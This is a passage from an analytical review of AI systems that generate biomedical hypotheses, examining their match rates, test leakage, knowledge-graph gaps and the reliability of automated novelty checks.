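A match rate of 38% sounds respectable for a choice among eleven relations, where random guessing would score 9%. However, most of the eleven cannot apply to these questions. Every test triple involves diabetes, and Yang and colleagues' table of valid relations lists only three for any pair that includes a disease:

| Pair | Valid relations |
|---|---|
| Chemical and disease | associate, cause, treat |
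| Gene and disease | associate, inhibit, stimulate |
| Genetic variant and disease | associate, cause, prevent |

Guessing among three relations would score about 33%. But the agent may not answer "associate", so only two possible answers remain. Let *a* be the share of test triples whose published relation is "associate". The agent can never match those, and it has an even chance on the others, so random guessing between the two remaining relations would score

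(1 − *a*) ÷ 2.

If none of the test triples is an "associate", guessing scores 50%, and every version in the table did worse than that. If half of them are, guessing scores 25% and a perfect agent could score only 50%, which would make 38% a fairly good result. Yang and colleagues do not give a chance level, and their text doesn't state *a*, the share of test triples that are "associate". The best single agent matched 38.42% without ever answering "associate", so *a* can be at most 61.58%, and the chance level must lie between 19% and 50%. The double agent's 17.51% is below that range.

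The double agent's score fell so low partly because it gave answers that could not be right. Yang and colleagues report that it proposed a wider variety of relations, including "interact" and "compare", but their table does not allow either of these for a pair that includes a disease. They count the variety as greater diversity and describe the single agent as biased towards causal relations such as "treat", "cause" and "inhibit", yet only those causal relations could match such a pair. A few lines of code that blocked invalid relations would have prevented these errors.

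### Why the novelty figures say little

Yang and colleagues also report that at least 98% of the agent's proposals were absent from the database, which they take as a sign that the agent has a strong understanding of novelty. However, they built the test set from triples that were not yet in the database, so nearly any proposal about these pairs will be absent from it. Plain prompting, which had no access to the database, reached 94.35%.

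The remaining gap is ten triples that plain prompting produced even though they were already in the database. These were certain to be wrong because the database contains no test answers. The agent avoided such errors by looking up the pair first.

That should also have raised the match rate. When a pair has only two permitted relations and the database already contains one of them, the other is the only answer left. The look-up could therefore have turned up to ten misses into matches, depending on how many of the published answers were "associate". The best single agent had only three more matches than plain prompting.

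### BioDisco's two tests

Ke and colleagues ran two time-split tests of BioDisco. The first used 134 research backgrounds from the August 2023 papers that Qi and colleagues had collected, each paired with the hypothesis from the same paper. BioDisco received each background and generated its own hypothesis. To prevent leakage, Ke and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose training data ended in September 2021, and limited the literature search to articles from before the end of 2022.

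Ke and colleagues used cosine similarity to measure how closely BioDisco's hypotheses matched the published ones. A program converts each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculates how closely two lists point in the same direction, with 1 meaning exactly the same direction. The median similarity was 0.68, compared with 0.34 for pairs of published hypotheses on unrelated topics.

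The dates in this test are sound, but the comparison is too easy. BioDisco started from a background on the right topic, so its hypothesis would be closer to the published one than a hypothesis about some other disease would be. A sentence that only restated the background might also score above 0.34. A fairer comparison would use wrong hypotheses on the same topic, or hypotheses from a single model given the same background.

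In one of Ke and colleagues' examples, the published hypothesis was that a protein called PPFIBP1 may contribute to drug resistance in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. BioDisco proposed that PPFIBP1 makes myeloma cells resistant to the drug bortezomib by activating a signalling pathway called NF-κB, and the similarity score was 0.65. Both hypotheses link the protein to resistance, but the published one doesn't include NF-κB, so the match doesn't show whether that part is correct. In another example, the published hypothesis was about one receptor's role in regenerating damaged fly tissue, while BioDisco's was about a different signalling pathway in limb regeneration. This pair still scored 0.39, above the median for unrelated hypotheses.

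The second test is closer to BioVerge's. Ke and colleagues took 300 pairs of entities from TruthHypo, a benchmark built from PubTator3 and introduced in *Toward Reliable Scientific Hypothesis Generation* (Xiong, Xie and colleagues, 2025). BioDisco wrote a hypothesis about each pair, and a separate agent classified the hypothesis as proposing a positive or a negative relation.

| Pair | Accuracy | Positive relations identified | Negative relations identified |
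|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and gene | 90% | 92% | 88% |
| Disease and gene | 82% | 86% | 78% |
| Gene and gene | 83% | 88% | 78% |

These figures are much higher than BioVerge's, but chance is 50% here because there were two possible answers and equal numbers of each. Ke and colleagues left out TruthHypo's pairs with no known relation, reasoning that BioDisco is meant to propose relations rather than confirm their absence. BioDisco therefore never had to decide whether a relation existed. On the full benchmark, which includes those pairs, Xiong and colleagues reported a best accuracy of 66.95% for GPT-4o.

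Ke and colleagues did not run either test on a language model working alone or on BioDisco without its Critic, so neither result can show what the loop contributed.

### Leakage in the second BioDisco test

A more serious problem with the 82–90% accuracies is that BioDisco may have had access to some of the papers that the test relations came from. Ke and colleagues allowed it to search articles published up to December 2024, and they describe the test relations as coming from literature "published after 2024". Xiong and colleagues use the same phrase but evidently mean from the start of 2024 onwards, because they select test papers with PubMed numbers from 38,200,000 and say that this leaves only knowledge that was unavailable before 2024. Their own literature search stopped before 2023.

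BioDisco could therefore search almost a year of the literature that the test answers came from. Xiong and colleagues also kept only relations that more than one article had reported, so BioDisco had several chances to find each answer.

The model's training data may be a second source of leakage. Ke and colleagues say they used GPT-4.1 unless they specify otherwise, and they name no other model for this test. GPT-4.1's training data runs to June 2024, so it may include papers from the first five months of the test period.

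The paper's November 2025 revision keeps the same dates. It is unknown how much the leakage raised the accuracy. Ke and colleagues could find out by moving the literature cutoff back to December 2022 and using a model trained before 2024. Until someone does this, the result may show only that BioDisco can find published answers.

Li and colleagues' BioStudyBench shows that enforcing a strict date cutoff takes several safeguards. Its search tools filter queries by date, then check the date of every record returned, because databases sometimes assign 1 January to articles with incomplete dates. The tools also block the paper that contains the answer and remove links to later papers that cite it. In 17,429 tool calls, none of the 8,071 records returned was dated after the cutoff.

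### Results with newer models

Nobody has published a time-split test of BioVerge Agent or BioDisco with a model from 2026. BioVerge's 2024 findings would no longer be suitable for such a test, because current models have probably seen them in training. Two studies from 2026 tested newer models on fresh findings, but neither used a loop with a knowledge graph built from the literature.

*Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from BioVerge's, introduces DBench-Bio, a benchmark that can be renewed every month. A language model turns the abstract of each new paper into a question, such as how a certain drug slows a certain cancer, and a reference answer. A second call to a language model then scores each system's answer from 1 to 5 against the reference answer. The first two rounds had 4,231 questions from December 2025 and 3,791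 from January 2026. The systems tested included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken.

Scores were low for every system. Giving GPT-5-Mini a PubMed search limited to papers from before the test period made little difference, and Yang, Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already knew most of what the search returned. A single ReAct agent, similar to one of BioVerge's modules, and a team of five agents that included a Critic both improved on the plain model. The two scored about the same, and they also did so when run with stronger models on a sample of 1,000 questions.

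That is the closest thing to a recent test of whether a critic helps, and it showed no clear benefit. The team differed from the single agent in several ways besides the Critic, so the test doesn't isolate the Critic's effect. The choice of model mattered more than the design, since GPT-5.2 on its own did better than either kind of agent running on GPT-5-Mini.

Li and colleagues got a very different figure by asking an easier kind of question. They gave GPT-6 Sol, a current OpenAI model, the research questions from 2,131 papers published between July and September 2026, after the model's training data ended. The papers analysed existing data such as health surveys and hospital records. Without tools or data, the model had to predict whether each paper found a significant effect and in which direction.

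When a paper had found an effect, GPT-6 Sol was right 83% of the time. It was probably not reproducing papers from its training data. It labelled 85% of the findings as unfamiliar, and it was still right about 81% of the effects among them. Its accuracy was also about the same for papers from July, August and September, whereas any papers in the training data would more likely have come from July.

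A model can predict the direction of most published effects from the question alone. A loop may therefore do well on this kind of test only because its underlying model could have guessed the answers, so these tests need a baseline in which the same model is prompted without the loop. Predicting a mechanism is harder. DBench-Bio asked mainly for mechanisms, and scores were low.

Li and colleagues then selected 25 questions, mostly ones whose answers GPT-6 Sol had failed to predict, and let eight models download and analyse the public data. GPT-6 Astra passed 50.7% of these tasks from prior knowledge and 94.7% with data and tools. Claude Opus 5.5 went from 46.7% to 93.3%. The eight models gained 47 percentage points on average, far more than any evaluator added in the BioVerge results. BioVerge Agent and BioDisco have only papers and a graph to work from.

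### What a match rate leaves out

The BioVerge test supplies the two entities, and it includes only pairs with a published relation. In real use, someone has to choose the pair, which was also the hard part of Swanson's method. The 558,006 entities in BioVerge's knowledge base form about 156 billion possible pairs, most of which presumably have no relation worth reporting.

BioVerge Agent cannot answer that two entities are unrelated. If one in every hundred pairs a user entered had a real relation, and the agent named it correctly 38% of the time, only about one in 260 of its answers would be correct. The match rate would still be 38%, because the test leaves out unrelated pairs.

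Time-split tests also depend on what researchers publish, and they publish few negative results. Among the papers that Li and colleagues could score for both direction and significance, 1,673 had found an effect and only 101 had not. GPT-6 Sol was correct on 16% of those 101. It predicted a significant effect for 61% of the papers that found none, so it seems to have learned the literature's bias toward positive results. BioVerge's test set has no negative results, so the same bias would not lower an agent's score there.

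A proposal that doesn't match the published finding may still be true. One DBench-Bio question was how the compound brusatol slows stomach cancer. According to the paper, brusatol breaks down the enzyme P4HA2, which reduces the cell's production of lactate and, through several further steps, its ability to divide. The model's answer was that brusatol probably suppresses NRF2, a protein that protects cells from oxidative stress. This counted as an error, but a compound can act in more than one way, and the paper's finding doesn't rule out the model's answer. A proposal can also match a published finding that later turns out to be wrong.

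Ke and colleagues also object that time-split tests, including their own, treat the most predictable hypotheses as the best, even though a hypothesis can be valuable because it is surprising or because disproving it teaches researchers something. The short interval between cutoff and publication makes this worse. BioVerge's test findings all appeared within twelve months of the agent's knowledge cutoff, so the researchers behind many of them had probably thought of the hypothesis and started the experiments before that date.

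## When is an idea called new only because the knowledge graph lacks it?

A knowledge graph can show that somebody has published an idea, but it can't show that nobody has. Let *H* be the set of triples in the graph. Yang and colleagues count a proposal (*s*, *r*, *o*) as new if

(*s*, *r*, *o*) ∉ *H*,

which means that no edge labelled *r* runs from *s* to *o*. A researcher who asks whether an idea is new is asking about a different set, *P*, which contains every relation that anyone has published. A false "new" verdict occurs when a triple belongs to *P* but not to *H*. The reverse error also happens: if the extraction software adds a relation that no paper reported, the check may reject a new idea as known.

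An airline's timetable is complete by design, so if it lists no Sunday flight from Oslo to Lima, there is no such flight. Computer scientists call treating missing entries as false the closed-world assumption. A graph extracted from papers should be read under the open-world assumption, where a missing entry means only that the answer is unknown. BioVerge's "Is New" flag follows the closed-world assumption, because the evaluator cannot answer "unknown".

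An idea's absence from the graph is still some evidence that it is new, and this evidence is stronger when the graph is more complete. If the graph holds 60% of published relations, it lacks 40% of published ideas and nearly all unpublished ones. Absence then multiplies the odds that an idea is new by about 1 ÷ 0.4, or 2.5. If the graph held 95% of published relations, the factor would be about 20.

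### The heavy-metals verdict

In BioVerge's run on heavy metals and diabetic retinopathy, the evaluator answered "Is New: True" with a score of 75 after exact searches returned nothing and a broader one returned five articles on other subjects. Its first search, for the relation "cause" between the two entities, was bound to return nothing because the generator had already found that the database contained no relation of any kind between them.

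All the searches for relations and articles used the entity "Metals, Heavy", a heading in MeSH, the vocabulary the US National Library of Medicine uses to index articles. No search used cadmium, lead or mercury. The evaluator had a function that lists the narrower terms under a MeSH heading but did not call it. It then wrote that there was "limited direct literature" on the link, although it had found none.

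Most of the hypothesis that BioVerge's evaluator marked as new had already appeared in a 2020 paper by Zhu and Hua, *Serum essential trace elements and toxic metals in Chinese diabetic retinopathy patients*. They compared 44 people who had type 2 diabetes and retinopathy with 58 who had diabetes but no retinopathy and 33 healthy volunteers. The median serum cadmium level was about 48% higher in the patients with retinopathy than in the other patients with diabetes (p = 0.003), and about twice as high as in the healthy group. Zhu and Hua noted that cadmium causes oxidative stress by making mitochondria produce reactive oxygen molecules, and concluded that toxic metals make retinopathy worse.

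The paper doesn't prove the hypothesis. Zhu and Hua measured everyone only once, so they can't show whether the cadmium or the retinopathy came first. The patients with retinopathy had also had diabetes for longer (a median of 10 years, compared with 3.5 years for the others), and their blood sugar was less well controlled, though Zhu and Hua adjusted for both differences when they tested how well cadmium levels identified retinopathy.

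An older study, Hasan's *Effects of trace elements on albumin and lipoprotein glycation in diabetic retinopathy* (2009), suggests the opposite. Among 42 patients with diabetes in Baghdad, average serum cadmium was 0.30 nanomoles per litre in the 28 with retinopathy and 0.58 in the 14 without it. The groups were small and the values varied widely. Among the patients with retinopathy, cadmium rose with the duration of diabetes, so a difference in duration like the one in Zhu and Hua's study could affect the comparison.

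Zhu and Hua wrote that nobody had yet reported on the relationship between retinopathy and the two toxic metals they studied, cadmium and cesium. Hasan had reported on cadmium and retinopathy eleven years earlier. People also wrongly call findings new, and a novelty check that relied on papers' own claims of novelty would repeat those errors.

At least one study reported a negative result for lead. *The Multi-Elemental Composition of the Aqueous Humor of Patients Undergoing Cataract Surgery* (Flieger, Dolar-Szczasny and colleagues, 2021) measured dozens of elements in the fluid at the front of the eye. Every sample contained lead, but neither lead nor cadmium differed significantly between the 10 patients with retinopathy and the 105 without it. Because only 10 patients had retinopathy, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

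The verdict was right only in that the database did not contain the triple. Researchers had already proposed that cadmium, a heavy metal, worsens diabetic retinopathy through oxidative stress, and had published conflicting measurements. The extension to heavy metals as a class and the part about inflammation may have been new. "Already proposed for cadmium, evidence mixed" would have been a more useful answer, but the flag allows only true or false.

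Two larger American studies published after the database's cutoff of 1 January 2024 don't count against the verdict on novelty, but they do bear on whether the hypothesis is true. *Association between serum heavy metal levels and diabetic retinopathy in NHANES 2011–2020* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 13 January 2024) reported no association between retinopathy and blood levels of lead, cadmium or mercury in 1,583 people with type 2 diabetes. *Associations of heavy metal exposure with diabetic retinopathy* (Meng, Gu and colleagues, August 2024) measured metals in the urine of 1,146 people with diabetes. It reported that retinopathy was associated with higher cobalt and antimony, and with higher mercury in people whose blood sugar was well controlled, but not with cadmium or lead. Both studies identified retinopathy by asking participants whether a doctor had told them that diabetes had affected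 their eyes. Their results make the evidence for cadmium in particular weaker than Zhu and Hua's paper alone would suggest.

### How published findings go missing

The extraction software may simply miss a relation. For example, an abstract might name a drug in its first sentence and report in its last that "the compound" shrank tumours, so the software has to connect the two. Wei and colleagues' F-score of 82.0% for PubTator3's relations gives an idea of how often this happens. The score is calculated from precision, *p*, and recall, *q*, the share of correct relations that the software finds:

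F = 2*pq* ÷ (*p* + *q*).

Even with perfect precision, an F-score of 82.0% requires a recall of at least 69%, so the software misses at most 31 of every 100 relations that human annotators mark in abstracts like those in the test. If precision and recall were equal, both would be 82%, and the software would miss 18 of every 100.

The software has several chances to extract a finding that appears in several abstracts. If it misses 18% of relations and its misses are independent, it will miss a relation in both of two abstracts only about 3% of the time. Real misses are probably not independent, because authors in one field tend to use similar wording, but well-studied relations should still be much less likely to be missing from the graph than ones reported only once. The graph is therefore least reliable for obscure findings. A language model is also less likely to have learned these in training,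 so the evaluator can't reliably supply what the graph lacks.

Yang and colleagues lost more triples when they cleaned the data. They removed triples with missing entity names or with a combination of entities and relation that was not in their table of valid types, and they removed articles without a date, title or abstract. These are sensible ways to improve a database, but each also removes evidence that an idea is already known. Freeman and colleagues, who had earlier added machine-made knowledge graphs to their search tool, also had trouble with coverage and write that sparse relation annotations limited the result.

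Even perfect extraction from abstracts would miss what appears only in the rest of the paper. Zhu and Hua's abstract reports that cadmium was higher in patients with retinopathy than in healthy people. The more informative comparison, with patients who had diabetes but no retinopathy, appears only in the results section, and the claim that toxic metals make retinopathy worse appears only in the discussion. PubTator3 extracts relations only from abstracts, and BioVerge's article search returns only titles and abstracts, so the agent could not have found either the comparison or the claim through these tools.

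Differences in naming cause other gaps, because PubTator3 can merge two synonyms only if it recognises both. For example, Zhu and Hua wrote "toxic metals" where BioVerge's query had "heavy metals". A reader sees that the two terms largely overlap, but a program may treat "toxic metals" as ordinary words or give it a different identifier.

Cadmium and heavy metals are separate nodes even when the software recognises both names correctly. An exact search for heavy metals and diabetic retinopathy will therefore miss an edge from cadmium to diabetic retinopathy, and a search for cadmium will miss a finding about "heavy metals". Someone has to decide how much a match on a related term counts. A paper on cadmium takes away much of the novelty of a claim about heavy metals in general, but little of the novelty of a claim about mercury.

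The relation label has to match as well. Zhu and Hua write in their abstract that toxic metals were "highly associated" with retinopathy. An extraction program would reasonably label this relation "associate". BioVerge's generator is not allowed to propose "associate", so it would have to propose "cause", and the exact triple would still be absent from the graph. This may happen often, since more than half of the relations in BioRED, the collection of annotated abstracts used to test PubTator3, are plain associations. An evaluator will find the "associate" edge if it searches for every relation between the two entities, but not if it searches only for the proposed triple.

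Edge direction can also make a known idea look new. Yang and colleagues treat an edge from *s* to *o* as different from an edge from *o* to *s*. That makes sense for "treat" but not for "interact", which has no direction. If the graph records that protein A interacts with protein B, a strict search for B interacting with A may find nothing.

PubTator3 has no relation type for negative findings, so the graph could not accurately record that Flieger and colleagues found no difference for lead. A system that relies on the graph may present lead and retinopathy as an unexplored pair, even though researchers have already studied it.

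Finally, graphs go out of date. Anyone who used BioVerge's database in December 2026 would miss both 2024 studies on metals and retinopathy, and BioDisco's 2022 graph could not have contained the 2025 mouse study on GPR153.

These gaps also affect time-split tests. Yang and colleagues used their own database to decide which findings were new in 2024, so the test set may include older findings that the database lacked or that a 2024 paper stated in broader terms. A model could have learned such a finding from a paper published years before the cutoff, in which case a correct answer would not be a prediction.

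### What share of "new" verdicts are false?

How often this happens depends on what share of the proposals is already published and what share of published relations the graph contains. Suppose, for illustration, that a generator makes 1,000 proposals, of which 400 are already published, and the graph holds 60% of published relations. The check finds 240 of the 400 published ideas in the graph and wrongly labels the other 160 as new. It also labels the 600 unpublished ideas as new, if we ignore false edges that would block some of them. Of the 760 ideas labelled new, 160, or 21%, are already published.

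In general, if *k* is the share of proposals already published and *c* is the share of published relations in the graph, the false share is

*k*(1 − *c*) ÷ [*k*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *k*)].

| Proposals already published | Graph holds 60% | Graph holds 80% | Graph holds 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9% | 5% | 1% |
| 40% | 21% | 12% | 3% |
| 80% | 62% | 44% | 17% |

The bottom row matters because language models learn from published papers, and plausible ideas on well-studied topics are often not new. When a generator mostly repeats known ideas, one in six "new" verdicts is false even if the graph holds 95% of published relations.

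The value of *c* should be the graph's coverage of the kind of ideas the generator proposes. This may be lower than its coverage of the whole literature, especially if the generator tends to propose obscure relations, where the graph has most of its gaps.

Whether the generator or the evaluator does the look-up also makes little difference. In the heavy-metals run, the generator searched the graph before it proposed anything. If it always did so, and dropped every idea it found there, the 240 recognised ideas would never reach the evaluator. The evaluator would then search the same graph and mark all 760 remaining proposals as new, and 21% of these verdicts would still be false. An evaluator can therefore approve nearly everything as new, as BioVerge's near-perfect novelty figures suggest, without catching any known ideas that the graph lacks.

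### Relabelling a rejected idea

A loop can make the problem worse because the generator gets another try. In BioVerge, the query fixes both entities, so if the evaluator marks a proposal as not new, the generator can change only the relation and the description. Of these, only a change of relation can alter the result of the graph check.

Sometimes the new label describes the same finding. Suppose a paper reports that a drug binds to a protein and lowers its level, but the software records only "negative correlate". The generator proposes "negative correlate", gets feedback that this is already known, and switches to "interact". That triple is absent from the graph, so it passes as new, even though the same paper reported the binding.

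In the example of 1,000 proposals, the check rejected 240 known ideas. If the generator relabels all of them and half then pass as new, 280 of the 880 "new" verdicts are false, or 32%. If all 240 pass, 400 of 1,000 are false, or 40%. This equals the share of known ideas in the original proposals, so the novelty check would have had no effect.

In other cases, the new label changes the meaning, and the result is new but wrong. Yang and colleagues' instructions give "insulin treats diabetes" as an example of a well-formed answer. For a chemical and a disease, the only relations allowed are "cause" and "treat". If the database already contains the triple with "treat", the only valid answer left is that insulin causes diabetes. The novelty check would pass this answer, so only the plausibility score could reject it.

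One remedy is to let the system return no hypothesis when the pair is already well known. Developers could also have it compare each revision with the rejected version and require the claim itself to differ, not just its label. Neither would take many resources, but the second requires judging whether the meaning has changed, and a graph look-up isn't enough for that.

### Searching more widely

A better check would search for related triples as well as the exact one. Let *N*(*s*) be the set containing *s*, its synonyms and its narrower terms, and define *N*(*o*) in the same way. The program would look for any edge, with any label and in either direction, between a member of *N*(*s*) and a member of *N*(*o*). For heavy metals and diabetic retinopathy, it would also look for edges that link cadmium, lead, mercury or another heavy metal to diabetic retinopathy or one of its subtypes. Ordinary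 code can run this search every time, so the check need not depend on the model calling the right function.

The wider search will return many relations that are not the proposed idea. If the program rejected a proposal on any match, it would discard many new ideas along with the known ones. It is safer to treat each match as a reason to read the article behind it.

A direct text search does not depend on extracted relations. The abstracts of Zhu and Hua and of Hasan both contain "cadmium" and "diabetic retinopathy", so a PubMed search for both terms should find them even if PubTator3 extracted nothing from either one. BioVerge's own text search depends more on the graph, because it appears to cover only articles linked to at least one triple. There are about 8.9 million of these, whereas Freeman and colleagues put PubMed at more than 37 million abstracts. Many of the others are on unrelated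 subjects, but an article may be absent from both the graph and the text search if the extraction software missed its only relevant relation.

SKiM-GPT, a program by Freeman and colleagues, searches PubMed abstracts for exact words, and a user can join synonyms with "or". Adding synonyms finds more abstracts, but some use an ambiguous term in the wrong sense, so a small language model filters the results. In a test on 72 abstracts, the filter kept 46 of the 48 relevant ones and 8 of the 24 irrelevant ones. Freeman and colleagues deliberately tuned it to keep too many abstracts rather than too few. That is also the right choice for a novelty check, because losing one relevant abstract can produce a false "new" verdict, while keeping an irrelevant one only adds some reading.

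Having a language model read the papers takes little time or money. SKiM-GPT evaluated 159 abstracts in about 14 minutes for $8.62, while human experts took an average of 8.4 hours each. These figures are from 2025, and the cost of using language models has fallen since. A model that reads the papers has the evidence available, but it can still misjudge whether one of them contains the same idea.

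Text search can still miss earlier findings. An abstract search would find Zhu and Hua's paper but not its comparison of patients with and without retinopathy, which is in the body text. For the few ideas a laboratory is seriously considering, it makes sense to have a specialist or librarian search the full texts before anyone orders materials.

### Planting known findings

None of these remedies measures how often the check still fails. BioVerge's main novelty figure can't measure it either, because Yang and colleagues calculated it from the same database the agent searches. Every idea wrongly judged new because of a gap in that database counts as a success.

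Yang and colleagues also had a language model rate, from 0 to 100, how much each description differed in meaning from earlier articles on the same entities. Ratings averaged between 63 and 66 in the main experiments for every version, including plain prompting. This measure uses text, but a rating of 65 doesn't show whether someone had already published the idea.

Developers can directly test how often an evaluator marks published findings as new. They could, for example, rewrite 100 published findings as proposals, mix them with the generator's own, and count how many of the planted findings the evaluator marks as new. If it marks 20, the estimated error rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 29%. With 400 planted findings and the same rate, the interval would narrow to about 16% to 24%.

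The developers should take the findings from outside the graph, such as from the full text of papers or reviews by specialists. If they take them from the graph, the check will recognise nearly all of them and the error rate will look close to zero. The findings should also be about as obscure as the generator's usual proposals, because an evaluator might recognise "tamoxifen treats breast cancer" from its training, without searching, but miss a link between cadmium and retinopathy that only a few papers have reported. Some findings should be worded differently from the original paper, with a broader term, a synonym or a different relation label, so that the developers can see which kind of mismatch causes the most errors.

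The test also needs ideas that are new, because an evaluator that marked everything as known would catch every planted finding. Findings published after the database's cutoff can be used if a person has checked that they were not published earlier with different wording.

The planted findings give the miss rate, 1 − *c*, but the share of false "new" verdicts also depends on *k*. If the miss rate is 20% and 40% of proposals are already published, about 12% of "new" verdicts would be false. With the same 40%, the miss rate's confidence interval of 13% to 29% puts that share between roughly 8% and 16%. To estimate *k*, someone has to search the literature by hand for a random sample of the generator's proposals, and even a careful search will miss some earlier papers.

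Yang and colleagues did not report a test with planted findings. Many developers don't describe any way of verifying novelty. Ding and colleagues examined 24 automated research systems, mostly in AI and machine learning rather than biomedicine, and found that only 38% reported one. The figure is approximate because the people who classified the systems agreed less about novelty checks than about whether a system's code was public.

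## Can a language model tell from the literature whether an idea is new?

Checking novelty against papers avoids the gaps in a knowledge graph, but it works only if a search finds the closest earlier paper and a language model recognises the idea in it. In a test on machine-learning research, two models from 2024 recognised a reworded idea about 89% of the time when given the source paper. When they had to find the paper themselves, they succeeded 51% and 69% of the time. Newer models that graded novelty on a five-point scale did little better than giving every idea the middle grade.

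### From idea to verdict

The check begins by turning the idea into search queries. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) describes a biomedical version in which a language model splits a research question into the intervention, biological target, measured outcome and organism, then adds synonyms for each. For the heavy-metals hypothesis, the search could miss Zhu and Hua's paper if the synonyms include neither "toxic metals" nor "cadmium". The instructions for *Brain AI Scientist* (2026), a psychiatry system, state that a query works best if the model can recall the paper's exact title or authors, but this helps only with papers the model can already identify.

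The program then retrieves papers, often only a few. In *Real PMIDs, Wrong Papers* (2026), which is about agents that check biomedical claims, an agent can run up to four PubMed searches and gets five results from each, so it sees at most 20 abstracts. By default, the search returns only articles that match every term in the query. A long, precise query may therefore return nothing, while a short one may match thousands of articles, and the closest one may not be in the top five.

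Systems that collect more papers have to rank them. *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (Shahid, Radensky and colleagues, 2025) describes the Idea Novelty Checker, which combines keyword searches with a search for passages that resemble the whole idea. It keeps the 100 papers closest in meaning to the idea, then has GPT-4o rank them by how well they match its purpose, mechanism, evaluation and application. Only the top ten are used in the final novelty judgment, so papers ranked lower cannot affect it.

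Finally, a language model compares the idea with those ten papers and labels it "novel" or "not novel", with reasons. Shahid and colleagues count an idea as novel if it differs from every retrieved paper in its purpose, mechanism or evaluation, combines these in a new way, or applies them in a new field. Under this generous rule, a repeat of the fish-oil trial could count as new if the researchers measured blood flow differently.

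The program also needs a rule for when the model reaches no decision. AI Scientist, an automated research system from 2024, looks for a phrase such as "decision made: novel" in the model's text. Shahid and colleagues first write that AI Scientist treats an idea as novel if no decision appears, but they later write that it defaulted to "not novel" for 18 of their 32 test ideas. In a loop, a default of "novel" would approve every idea whose search was inconclusive.

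### Experts who looked for a source

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 language technology researchers to assume that AI-written research documents copied earlier work, and to find the source. Of the 50 documents, 36 were new proposals that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote using a program called AI Researcher, four were proposals that the program's developers had published as examples, and ten were papers by AI Scientist.

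The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (the method matches one or two earlier papers point by point). A score of 4 meant that a large part of the method combined two or three earlier works without credit. For every score of 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi wrote to the source papers' authors and adjusted the score after hearing from them.

Based on the experts' claims alone, 18 of the 50 documents (36%) scored 4 or 5. The source authors confirmed 12 of these, or 24% of all 50 documents, seven with a score of 5 and five with a score of 4. Some of the other source authors could not be reached. With so few documents, the 95% confidence interval for the confirmed share is about 14% to 37%. Five of the 12 confirmed cases were among the 14 published examples, and the other seven were among the 36 new proposals (19%). The new proposals had already passed AI Researcher's novelty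 check, which rejects only about 1% of proposals.

One of the published examples proposed a way to estimate how certain a language model is of its answers. It used a "resonance graph" in place of a 2023 paper's "weighted adjacency matrix", a table that describes a graph. The rest of the method also matched the paper, and its authors confirmed the correspondence. Gupta and Pruthi call such cases plagiarism, but a novelty check should flag the idea whether the model copied it or arrived at it independently.

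People who expect to find copying may see too much of it, and in four cases the source authors lowered an expert's score by two points or more. The source authors may also be biased, since researchers can be quick to recognise their own work in someone else's. The experts chose which three of five proposals to examine, so the 36 were not a random sample. But the experts had limited time and probably missed some sources.

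### Finding the paper and recognising the idea

Gupta and Pruthi also ran a test with planted ideas, the kind of test missing from the BioVerge paper. They took 480 published papers and had GPT-4o rewrite each as a proposal that disguised its source. They then measured how often two models detected the copying under three conditions:

| Model | Source paper supplied | From memory, without a search | With a search of Semantic Scholar |
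|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.8% | 1.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-4o | 89.0% | 32.7% | 68.5% |

Semantic Scholar is a free index of research papers. Most of the failures happened in the search. Assuming the models recognised sources they found as reliably as sources they were given, Claude's searches found about 58% of the sources and GPT-4o's found about 77%. GPT-4o may have had an advantage because it wrote the proposals.

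Two other tools did worse. OpenScholar, which searches 45 million papers, and the commercial plagiarism detector Turnitin caught none of the 36 planted proposals that Gupta and Pruthi gave them. For the real documents with confirmed sources, OpenScholar listed the right paper once and Turnitin never did. Turnitin matches text, so it misses copied ideas that have been thoroughly reworded.

The planted test was easy in some ways. Each proposal had a single source, and the sources all came from an earlier Semantic Scholar search, so the index contained them. However, Gupta and Pruthi made the test harder by allowing only five rounds of searching, half as many as AI Researcher normally uses. They included no new ideas, so the test does not measure false alarms.

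The two models missed 31% and 49% of the planted ideas. If a biomedical novelty check missed published ideas at the same rates, and 40% of a generator's proposals were already published, between 17% and 25% of the check's "new" verdicts would be wrong. A current agent that can run dozens of searches and read full papers would probably miss fewer, but nobody has published a repeat of this test with a model from late 2026.

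### Why raters and searchers disagree

Gupta and Pruthi used AI Researcher partly because experts in an earlier study by its developers, Si, Yang and Hashimoto, had rated its ideas as more novel than ideas written by human researchers. The "resonance graph" proposal was one of the program's ideas in that study, and the reviewers did not notice its source.

A person who rates an idea's novelty mostly compares it with papers they remember. The experts who rated Co-Scientist's hypotheses, for example, judged whether anyone had published them "to the best of the expert's knowledge". An idea can get a higher rating because its wording is unfamiliar or because the rater hasn't read the relevant papers. A person asked to find an earlier source for the idea must open papers and compare them with it, and one close match is enough to show that the idea is old.

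Other people can check a match in the literature, but it is hard to verify a high novelty rating, which measures how new an idea seems to one reader. Verified matches give only a minimum for the number of old ideas, because an empty search doesn't prove that an idea is new.

Readers often disagree about whether an idea is new. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026), three doctoral students rated the same 20 ideas. The average correlation between two students' novelty ratings was 0.42 when they judged the ideas against the papers the generator had read, but only 0.14 when they judged them against the wider literature. Twenty ideas are too few for precise figures, but when experts disagree this much, an automatic check can hardly match all of them closely.

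### Grading novelty when the papers are supplied

*Is this Idea Novel?* (Schopf and Färber, 2026) presents RINoBench, a benchmark that tests only how well a model judges novelty, without requiring it to search for related papers. The benchmark has 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in 2022 and 2023. The model receives an idea and about 25 related papers, then grades the idea's novelty from 1 ("not novel") to 5 ("highly innovative and novel"). The correct grades come from the conference reviewers' scores, and the benchmark includes only submissions on which the reviewers largely agreed.

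GPT-5, the best of the seven models tested, had an average F-score of 17.2% across the five grades, lower than the roughly 18.5% expected from picking grades at random. The table adds newer results from Wang and colleagues, who tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models in 2026. The first two rows are calculated from the number of test ideas with each grade.

| Method | Correct grade | Average error, in grades | Average F-score | Rank correlation with reviewers |
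|---|---|---|---|---|
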